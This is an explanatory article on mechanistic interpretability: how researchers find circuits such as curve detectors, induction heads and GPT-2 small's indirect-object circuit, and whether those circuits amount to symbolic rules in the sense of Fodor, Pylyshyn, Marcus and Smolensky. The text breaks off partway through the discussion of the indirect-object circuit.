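# How Rule-Like Circuits Are Found in Language Models, and Whether They Are Symbolic

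## What a circuit is, and what would make it symbolic

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that accounts for one thing the network does. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a network's internals to try to work out what it computes, roughly as an engineer might recover a program's logic from a compiled file. Since about 2020 they have extended this work from image classifiers to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which predict how a given text continues.

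Some of the circuits researchers have found look like rules. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store ...", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". A short rule, "give the name that has occurred only once", predicts what the model does with other names too. Nobody wrote this rule into the model; training adjusted about 124 million numbers to improve its predictions. The question is whether the network carries out the rule, using something like the variables of a computer program, or only produces the same outputs as such a program. Philosophers and psychologists were already arguing about this in the 1980s, mostly without trained networks whose internals they could examine and test.

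### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-2). It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The result is the starting value of a running sum at that position, called the residual stream. The rest of the model reads from these streams and adds to them.

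Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) add their outputs to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average the value vectors from the same positions, multiplies the result by a matrix, and adds it to the stream. In "The keys on the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" can copy from "keys" the information that the subject is plural. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP.

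At the last position, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model's probabilities come from exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "are" is 3 higher than the logit for "is", the model gives "are" about twenty times the probability. Researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. This difference is unaffected by anything that raises or lowers both logits equally.

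### The model as a graph

Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to any head or MLP splits into the separate contributions of everything that came before it, though a rescaling step that follows complicates the arithmetic a little. The model can therefore be drawn as a computational graph, in which each head and each MLP is a node and each contribution from one node to a later one is an edge. Edges can skip layers, since whatever layer 1 adds to the stream is still there at layer 9. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small's graph.

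Researchers can partly choose how finely to divide a model when they draw its computation as a graph. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the connections must be true to the model's computation, but that several graphs meet this requirement. Researchers can split an attention head into its query, key and value, split an MLP into single neurons, or draw a separate node for each token position. A finer graph allows a more detailed explanation but takes more computation to search.

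A circuit is a subgraph, running from the inputs to the logits, that researchers think explains one behaviour. Hanna and colleagues look for the smallest faithful subgraph, where faithful means that the model still shows the behaviour when they corrupt every edge outside the subgraph. Faithfulness justifies studying the circuit instead of the full graph.

The circuit researchers discussed here isolate part of an existing model without changing its weights. People sometimes call this "distilling" a circuit, but elsewhere in machine learning, distillation means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Conmy and colleagues also use "dataset" to mean a collection of prompts that bring out the behaviour being studied, and they train no model on these prompts.

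### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablation, which means removing the information it carries and seeing how the output changes. The test requires pairs of prompts and a metric. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, the two prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, which decides the verb. The clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is".

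In an invented example, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is 3.0 on the clean input and −1.0 on the corrupted one, a gap of 4.0. Activation patching runs the model on the corrupted input again, but replaces the output of a single attention head with that head's output on the clean input. If this raises the logit difference from −1.0 to 1.4, the head has restored 2.4 of the 4.0, or 60 per cent of the gap. In general, the share recovered is (*m* − *b′*) / (*b* − *b′*), where *b* is the clean score, *b′* is the corrupted score and *m* is the score after the intervention.

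One can also patch the head's corrupted value into a clean run, which may give a different estimate of how much the head matters. The logit difference might fall only from 3.0 to 2.6, a loss of 10 per cent. That would happen if a second head carried the same information about the subject's number. Restoring either head helps a great deal when both are corrupted, but corrupting one has little effect when the other is intact. How much a head matters therefore depends on what the rest of the model is doing at the time.

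Testing a whole circuit extends the same operation to every edge outside it. Let *i* be 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside, let *z* be the output of the node at the edge's start in the current run, and let *z′* be that node's output on the corrupted input. Each node then receives, summed over its incoming edges,

*i* · *z* + (1 − *i*) · *z′*.

The formula gives the ordinary model on the clean input if the circuit includes every edge, and the model on the corrupted input if it includes none. The *z* in the formula is a node's output during the patched run. It may differ from the node's clean output because corruption earlier in the model can affect the node's inputs. Hanna and colleagues score the result with the same ratio as above, and a circuit that scores near 1 behaves on the task much as the full model does.

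The simplest replacement for the missing information is zero, but zero is arbitrary. Imagine a head whose output, along some direction, is 10 when the subject is plural and 9 when it is singular. Only the difference of 1 indicates whether the subject is singular or plural. The other 9 units are present on every sentence, and the later layers were trained with them there. Setting the output to zero removes both, so the model may break for reasons unrelated to singular and plural. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts, 9.5, keeps the constant part and removes the signal, but 9.5, like zero, is a value the head never produces on these sentences. Resampling avoids this problem by using the head's value from another real input, such as the 9 from a sentence with a singular subject.

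According to Conmy and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2022) argued that zeros and averages both push a model too far from activations it could actually have. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because more interpretability projects have used it. Hanna and colleagues also object to zeros but think averages are reasonable in practice. Resampling reduces the problem of unrealistic activations but doesn't eliminate it, because values resampled one at a time can still form a combination that no single sentence would produce.

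Resampling leaves unchanged whatever the clean and corrupted prompts have in common. Both cabinet sentences call for a verb, so a component that only signals "a verb comes next" will score zero, even if the model would do badly without it. The experiment therefore finds a circuit for choosing between "are" and "is", and a different corrupted prompt could yield a different circuit for what seems like the same task.

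### Three claims about a rule

A faithful circuit shows researchers where a computation happens, but they still have to work out what the computation is. People often confuse three claims at this point.

On the weakest reading, the model's behaviour is rule-like, meaning that a short rule predicts its outputs over a stated set of inputs. An algorithmic reading adds that the steps inside the circuit correspond to the steps of a stated algorithm. A symbolic reading adds that the network represents the algorithm's variables so that they work the same way whatever their content, and that it can reuse these variables and bind them to values.

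A puzzle from the psychologist Gary Marcus helps to distinguish these. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus 2003), a chapter of a book first published in 2001, gives four training examples in which the output is the same four-bit string as the input: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. The people Marcus asked said that 1111 should give 1111. But the last bit is 0 in every example, so "copy the first three bits and write 0" fits the data equally well and gives 1110. A lookup table with four rows also fits, but has no output for 1111. Because all three are correct on every example, evidence for rule-like behaviour has to come from new inputs, chosen so that the rival rules give different outputs.

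If the table is enlarged to cover all sixteen four-bit strings, it agrees with the copying rule on every possible input, so no behavioural test can tell the two apart. Patching can, because it changes the parts inside each machine. If the copying machine has four wires, one for each bit, and runs on 1010, overwriting the second wire with its value from a run on 1110 changes the output to 1110, as the algorithm predicts. If the table is built from sixteen units, one for each row, no unit stands for the second bit, so no single overwrite will reliably change that bit and leave the others alone. An algorithmic reading needs evidence that intervening on a part that supposedly carries a variable has the effects the algorithm predicts for a change in that variable, and not just a name that fits what the part seems to do on ordinary inputs.

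An algorithmic reading of a circuit can hold where a symbolic one fails. Suppose a network identifies who loves whom, and stores "John loves the girl" by switching on one unit for John-as-lover and another for the-girl-as-loved. Intervening on these units might have exactly the effects predicted by an algorithm with a "lover" variable and a "loved" variable. But if John-as-lover and John-as-loved are unrelated units, the network has no general way to assign John to a role, only a separate unit for each pairing. With 1,000 names and five roles, it would need 5,000 units, while a system that could combine names and roles would need 1,005 parts and a way of joining them. To support a symbolic reading, researchers would have to move a value's representation from one role to another, preferably one the value never filled in training, and find that the same later components handle it correctly.

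### Where the criteria for symbols come from

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) is the best-known attack on connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units with weighted links. It defines the "Classical" alternative by two conditions. First, complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Second, processes respond to that structure. For example, an operation that turns "P and Q" into P works on every expression of that form, however long P and Q are.

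Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this with two machines. The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever "A&B" appears there it writes "A", which is literally a part of what it has just read. The second has a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A". It draws the same inference, but changing its labels would not affect how it runs. The names given to attention heads in a circuit diagram raise the same difficulty, because the heads would do the same thing under any other names. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore require that the physical counterparts of the symbols, and their structure, cause the behaviour. Showing that the behaviour changes when the structure is changed would at least begin to meet that requirement, whereas reading a sentence's structure off a model's activations would not.

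They do not require the rule itself to be written down anywhere in the system. They also do not require the underlying machine to be something other than a neural network, since a network can implement a Classical system. Critics of symbolic readings sometimes demand these things.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for structure is systematicity. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", as we would expect if both thoughts consist of the same parts. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might know only one of the sentences, since any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. For human minds, the argument is an inference to the best explanation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say they see no other explanation. It also suggests a test for circuits. A network that handles one arrangement but fails on the reverse probably lacks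 the structure. Passing is weaker evidence that a network has it, because a network without it would also pass after enough training on both arrangements.

Marcus emphasises operations over variables. Such an operation, for example *f*(*x*) = *x*, works the same way whether or not the value of *x* is familiar, whereas a table that pairs 1 with Adam and 2 with Eve has no output for an entry it lacks. He concentrates on functions in which every new input has a new output, because memory cannot help there. In one of his tests, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga", then heard new syllables that either kept the pattern ("wo fe wo") or broke it ("wo fe fe"). They attended longer to the ones that broke it, though they had heard none of these syllables during the training. He also cites a pointing task in which people did not generalise freely.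 When experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations, people's corrections faded with distance from those locations, so how far people generalise has to be measured in each case.

His verdict on a neural network depends on how it represents variables. If it gives a variable a single input node, so that the number 6 is simply an activation of 6, then (with some caveats) it must apply the same function to every value. If it spreads the variable over many nodes, as transformers do, it may implement the general operation or may learn each piece separately. In the opening chapter of the same book, *Cognitive Architecture* (2003), he divides symbol manipulation into three hypotheses that can be true or false independently: that a system represents relations between variables, that it has recursively structured representations, and that it distinguishes individuals from kinds.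 A circuit that copies a name bears only on the first. He treats whether a given network implements any of this as an empirical question, with neither answer assumed by default.

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist who answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, argues that symbols can be both real and inexact. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) uses a method Pylyshyn suggested for finding the part of a network's state that represents coffee, which is to subtract the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder represents coffee, but it includes features like brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee gives a different remainder. The coffee patterns share a family resemblance and are similar enough for later processing to treat them in nearly the same way, whereas a symbolic program would use the identical token each time.

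He also describes a small network that answers questions about an electrical circuit. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, it always obeys Ohm's law, "as though the model had those laws written down inside it". Given contradictory information, it breaks the law and satisfies as many constraints as it can. The network works by balancing many competing soft constraints, which produce behavior that matches the law only under good conditions. A language-model circuit that researchers have tested only on well-formed prompts could likewise appear to follow a rule while working through soft constraints.

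Smolensky's later paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990), gives the mathematics for joining a value to a variable inside a vector. Each position in a sentence, or role, has its own vector, and so does the word that fills it, called the filler. Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's produces a grid, and the grids for all the roles are added together. This method distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", which would have the same sum if the word vectors were simply added, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Suppose cats is (2, 1), dogs is (1, 3), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes a grid with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), while "dogs chase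 cats" becomes one with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Multiplying the first grid by the subject vector returns (2, 1), which is cats.

Recovery is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Three role vectors in two dimensions can't meet this condition, so adding a third role here would cause the recovered fillers to mix. The method gives researchers a specific structure to look for in a trained network. McCoy and colleagues report that grids of this kind, after a linear transformation, closely approximate representations in several language models.

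The disagreement matters most for a circuit that works for most names but fails on a few. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, errors alone do not rule out symbols. They attribute people's trouble with deeply nested sentences to limited memory, which restricts the use of a general ability. Smolensky expects errors. But the two accounts suggest different patterns of error. If a circuit fails when it has to track too many names, regardless of which names they are, limited capacity would explain the failure, and both sides can accept that. If it fails on particular names, or on a familiar name in an unfamiliar role, then its variable depends on the name that fills it, which should not happen in an operation over variables.

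## From image features to induction heads, 2020 to 2022

The current search for circuits began with InceptionV1, an older network that classifies photographs. A group at OpenAI spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons in it. According to Distill, the online journal that published their work, the network has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims in *Zoom In*. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often just a single neuron, that stands for something like a curve or a floppy ear. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, which they call universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They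 describe the claims as "deliberately speculative" and compare them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong. They had only anecdotal evidence for universality, because it came from a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, that had turned up in several image networks.

### The curve detector

Curve detectors are a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation, which differs from neuron to neuron. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four of which concern what makes them fire. Optimising an image to excite one of the neurons as much as possible produces a curve. The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected orientation. Artificial curves also excite it, but straight lines and sharp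 corners have little effect. As researchers rotate a photograph, the neuron gradually stops firing and the next one in the family starts.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined one of these neurons more closely in *Curve Detectors*. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron, and his labels matched the activations well. The match was less clear for weak activations, which are far more common than strong ones. He had noticed no curve in many of the weakly activating images, though closer analysis found subtle curves in some. When the researchers weighted activations by their size, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

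The remaining arguments come from the network's weights. A curve detector takes input from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer, over a 5×5 grid of positions. The positive weights from a cruder detector with the same orientation form a curve across the grid, surrounded by negative or near-zero weights. The curve detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one. Weights from cruder detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along that same curve. In curve detectors that prefer another orientation, the whole pattern is rotated to match. Later neurons use the output to detect circles and spirals, as one would expect. Olah and colleagues admit they do not know what many of the smaller weights do.

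Finally, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits*. They built a network and set its weights by hand, using the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. Its curve neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. Giving the parts plausible names would not have been enough to choose those weights. The test shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, though InceptionV1 may do other things as well.

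### Logic without variables

Olah and colleagues also report circuits that implement AND, OR or XOR (one or the other but not both) over visual features. One neuron detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with car windows at the top, which is roughly an AND. Two mirrored pathways run through three layers, one detecting dog heads that face left and the other detecting dog heads that face right. Later neurons respond to either, which makes the circuit an OR, and the pathways inhibit each other, which makes it a little like an XOR. The researchers were surprised that training had produced such an orderly structure, because the network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

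These circuits support an algorithmic reading, most strongly for curves, because the steps are visible in the weights and someone has rebuilt them. They do not support a symbolic reading, because each circuit is tied to particular features. The car circuit combines wheels with windows and cannot combine other features instead. The dog circuit has separate parts for left and right, much like the imagined network with one unit for John-as-lover and an unrelated one for John-as-loved.

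Even the labels on neurons were sometimes unreliable, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them has to represent 25 possible connections. InceptionV1 also has a car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers call this superposition and think it saves neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. The network can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

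Readers raised further doubts in an online discussion soon after the essay appeared. One worried that researchers would get very good at telling stories about 95 per cent of a network's weights while something important remained hidden in the other 5 per cent. Another suggested rebuilding a network from only the parts people understood and measuring how much worse it performed, which is close to what researchers now call a faithfulness test. A third thought that very deep networks with residual connections, which transformers also have, looked more like a gradual "massaging" of the data than a decision tree a person could follow.

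### From features to attention heads

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda, Olah and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the programme to language models. They started with very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs.

They also changed the unit of study from features to whole attention heads. The residual stream has no natural axes, because the model would behave the same if the stream were rotated and every matrix that reads from it or adds to it were rotated to match. There is therefore no reason to expect a single number in the stream to mean anything. MLP neurons are more like the neurons in InceptionV1, but the researchers had little success in interpreting them. Heads were easier because each one adds its output to the stream independently of the others in its layer. However, MLPs hold about two thirds of an ordinary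 transformer's parameters, and this approach explained little about them. A head is also a coarser unit than a feature, since the same head may move many kinds of information.

Elhage and colleagues split each head into a part that determines where it attends and a part that determines what it copies from there. Let *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O* be the head's query, key, value and output matrices, *x* the stream at the current position and *y* the stream at an earlier one. Leaving out the rescaling step, the attention score between the two positions is

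*x*ᵀ(*Q*ᵀ*K*)*y*,

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. If the head attends only to the earlier position, it adds

(*OV*)*y*

to the stream at the current one. The QK matrix, *Q*ᵀ*K*, affects only the attention weights, and the OV matrix, *OV*, affects only what the head writes once those weights are fixed.

Since the stream is a sum, the logits of a one-layer model without MLPs are also a sum, with one term for each path from the input tokens to the output. Let *E* be the embedding matrix and *U* the unembedding matrix. The direct path contributes *UE*, which roughly records the tokens that tend to follow each token. Each head contributes a term with two tables. The table *E*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*KE* gives how strongly one token attends to another, and *UOVE* gives how an attended token changes the logits. Each table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so it has about 2.5 billion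 entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

A one-layer model is therefore something like a large set of lookup tables, which causes predictable mistakes. If a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". This happens because one table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the other links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither covers all three words together. Most heads in these models copy earlier tokens, but only to places where the training data made those tokens plausible.

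### How an induction head works

A model with two layers can do better, because heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first have written. Given [A][B] … [A], an induction head makes [B] more likely to come next. In the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Dursleys" is several tokens long, and the last two are "urs" and "leys". The second time "urs" appears, the computation goes like this:

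1. At the first "leys", a previous-token head in layer one has attended one position back and copied the identity of "urs" into the stream. The stream there now represents both "leys" and the fact that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head in layer two computes a query from the current token. Its keys depend on which token came before each position, so the best match is at the first "leys".
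3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token it finds there, which raises the logit of "leys".

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head through its keys. Let *a* and *b* be the embeddings of A and B, and *P* the previous-token head's OV matrix. If we ignore everything else in the stream, it holds *b* + *Pa* at B and just *a* at the second A. The attention score is then

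*a*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*K*(*b* + *Pa*) = *a*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Kb* + *a*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*KPa*.

To match tokens, the last term has to be large when the current token is the same as the one before the attended position, and small otherwise. The identity of B has little effect on where the head attends.

In an invented example, the text is A B C D A, and the score is 5 for a match and 0 for anything else. B then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97 per cent, of the attention. If full attention would add 4 to a token's logit, B's logit rises by about 3.9, which multiplies its odds against a token that isn't in the text by nearly 50.

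To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though knowing which words usually follow which was no help. The weights also supported the account, since all the induction heads had matching and copying matrices with mostly positive eigenvalues. This roughly means that tokens match themselves and raise their own logits. It holds only on average, and the researchers point out that such a matrix can still lower the logits of some tokens when they are copied. They later fixed a bug in the software behind one of their diagrams, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head account is therefore slightly too simple even for this model.

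### A rule for any token

The induction head was the first strong candidate for a content-independent rule in a language model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule that "applies regardless of what A and B are". There are 2.5 billion possible ordered pairs of tokens, so the model will usually never have seen a randomly chosen pair. Random pairs therefore provide the kind of test that Marcus asked for, because a table of familiar pairs would not help. The head succeeds on new pairs because the same weight matrices handle every token, and any token can be either A or B, so the model does not need a separate unit for each pairing.

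That is stronger evidence than the curve and car circuits offered, but it does not establish a symbolic reading. Only the pairings of tokens are new, because the model learned an embedding for each token in training, whereas Marcus's infants heard new syllables. The head could also copy some tokens badly and still have a good average over random tokens. And a test of copying does not show whether the model can reuse the link between A and B for other purposes. Researchers have since found induction heads that signal a position instead of copying a name, and "symbolic induction heads" that continue patterns of abstract variables.

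Different algorithms can also produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that work by a kind of pointer arithmetic. At the second A, an earlier head finds the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Testing on random tokens alone would not distinguish this algorithm from one that matches on the previous token.

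### How much do induction heads explain?

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text, and measured it by comparing the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) at the 50th and 500th tokens. Reading the weights of large models was impractical, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must find the earlier copy of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and raise the logit of that following token.

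"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) studied 34 models during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after a few billion tokens, and in-context learning jumped at the same time, typically from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. Ordinary one-layer models showed neither change. On a passage from Harry Potter, the models also got much better at predicting "leys" in "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" until then, so a model following the induction rule would make this mistake.

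Two interventions gave evidence for a link between induction heads and in-context learning beyond their appearing at the same time in training. In the first, the researchers altered some models so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position, a job otherwise done by a previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. In the second, removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The researchers had no such ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and rated the evidence there as only correlational. They noted that the jump in in-context learning might mark the point when models learn to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as just one result.

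They also found heads in a large model that copied random tokens but also matched text more loosely. One linked corresponding words in English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. This head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

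Later work has mostly upheld the copying mechanism and weakened the bigger hypothesis. Much of the debate concerns few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the 1 or 3 per cent of heads that scored highest on prefix matching, and concluded from the drop in performance that induction heads were essential. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) offer another explanation for results like this. Some induction heads are also function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task itself, such as "give the opposite". When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when random heads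 were removed. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt performance badly.

The two groups of heads also affect different measures. In all but the smaller models, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the loss comparison that Olsson and colleagues used, so that measure was a poor guide to few-shot learning. But Yin and Steinhardt found that some function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and they speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps models learn the function-vector mechanism.

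Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether models need to go through that stage. They trained a one-billion-parameter model without counting its loss on any token that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. After 5,000 steps, it could continue repeated random sequences only 13.3 per cent of the time, against 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. The model never went through the abrupt jump in training, yet it finally averaged 19.5 per cent on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers could not be copied by the induction rule, against 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. When the researchers made sure that the answer never appeared among the examples, it scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. These results suggest that few-shot learning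 does not require the sudden change, but they do not show that it can do without induction heads entirely, because the model still had some weak ones.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes for copying text. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads attend to the end of a word and copy its meaning. In Meta's Llama-2-7b, removing the concept heads hurt translation but not the copying of nonsense. Removing the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense, but the model could still copy ordinary English words. With its top 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a whole sentence it was asked to repeat. Successful copying of normal text is therefore weak evidence for a rule that ignores content, because the model could have copied the meaning instead.

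## How GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, 2022

GPT-2 small favours "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". An induction head would predict "the", the word that followed "to" earlier in the sentence. Both names are in the text, and the main clue for choosing between them is that John appears twice.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this choice through the model. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and wanted to explain a behaviour from input to output in an unsimplified language model. The circuit they found contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. It has since become a standard test case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts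 but wrongly credits Anthropic with the work.

### The task and the baseline

In the example, John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues write IO for the indirect object, S1 and S2 for the first and second mentions of the subject, and END for the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates. In most templates, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. In a couple, two people argue and then one says something to the other. The researchers filled in the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every word was a single token, so a given position always had the same grammatical role within a template. Each template came in two orders, with either the indirect object or the subject named first.

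Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the subject, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable in a typical case. The model preferred the correct name to the subject 99.3 per cent of the time and gave it an average probability of 49 per cent. A hundred names make 9,900 ordered pairs, so the model is unlikely to have memorised an answer for each. But all the names are common, and every template joins the two names with "and", which turned out to matter.

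To knock out a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". These have the same grammar as the task's sentences but no repeated name and no single right answer. The researchers didn't average over the task's own sentences because each contains a name twice, so the average would still carry the information that something was repeated. They averaged separately for each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

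### Path patching

Replacing a head's output shows that the head matters but not which later components use it. A head in layer 7 might affect the answer directly or by changing what a head in layer 9 does. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis, which separates direct from indirect effects, to language models. Wang and colleagues generalised this method into a technique they called path patching.

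Path patching needs two inputs: an original sentence from the task and a new one with three random names in place of the original names. It also needs a sender, which is a single head, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on both inputs and store what every head writes in each run.
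2. Run the original input again with the sender's output replaced by its value from the new input. Hold every other head at its stored original output, but recompute the MLPs and the rescaling steps.
3. During that run, record what would now reach the receiver.
4. Run the original input one last time, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it run normally.

The fall in logit difference between an ordinary run and the last run measures how much the path from sender to receiver matters. The researchers averaged this fall over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

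Step 2 separates the direct effect from the indirect one. For example, a receiver might add *x*, written by the sender, to *y*, written by a head in between that computes *y* = 1 + *x*/2. On the original input, *x* is 2, so *y* is also 2 and the receiver gets 4. On the new input, *x* is 0. Ordinary activation patching sets *x* to 0 and lets *y* fall to 1, so the receiver loses 3. Path patching sets *x* to 0 but holds *y* at 2, so the receiver loses only the direct effect, which is 2. The remaining 1 is the indirect effect through the head in between. "Direct" here means that the route passes through no other attention head, though it may pass through MLPs.

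Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They redraw the model's graph so that each path has its own copy of the input, then feed the original input to the paths that matter under a hypothesis and a different input to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. Their results suggest some caution about simple explanations. In a two-layer model, a simple version of the usual explanation of induction accounted for only 28 per cent of the effect of two induction heads, and a version with a few more paths accounted for 49 per cent.

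### The heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They began with the logits as the receiver and tried every head as the sender at END. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.)

These three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The researchers suspected that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this in two ways. In one test, across 500 sentences, the more attention a head gave to a name, the more it wrote in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

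For the other test, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name. They took the stream at the name's position just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95 per cent of 1,000 cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called this percentage the copy score and the heads name movers. The high scores are good evidence that each head's operation works the same way for different names, at least for common single-token ones, because the same matrix copied nearly all of them.

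Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Their copy score was 98 per cent with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, against 12 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident because confident mistakes produce a high loss in training.

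### What turns the name movers towards Mary

A name mover can copy either name, so the query at END has to direct its attention to the right one. The value matrix only copies, and the keys at the first mentions of Mary and John cannot encode which name will be repeated, because the stream at each position in GPT-2 holds nothing about later words.

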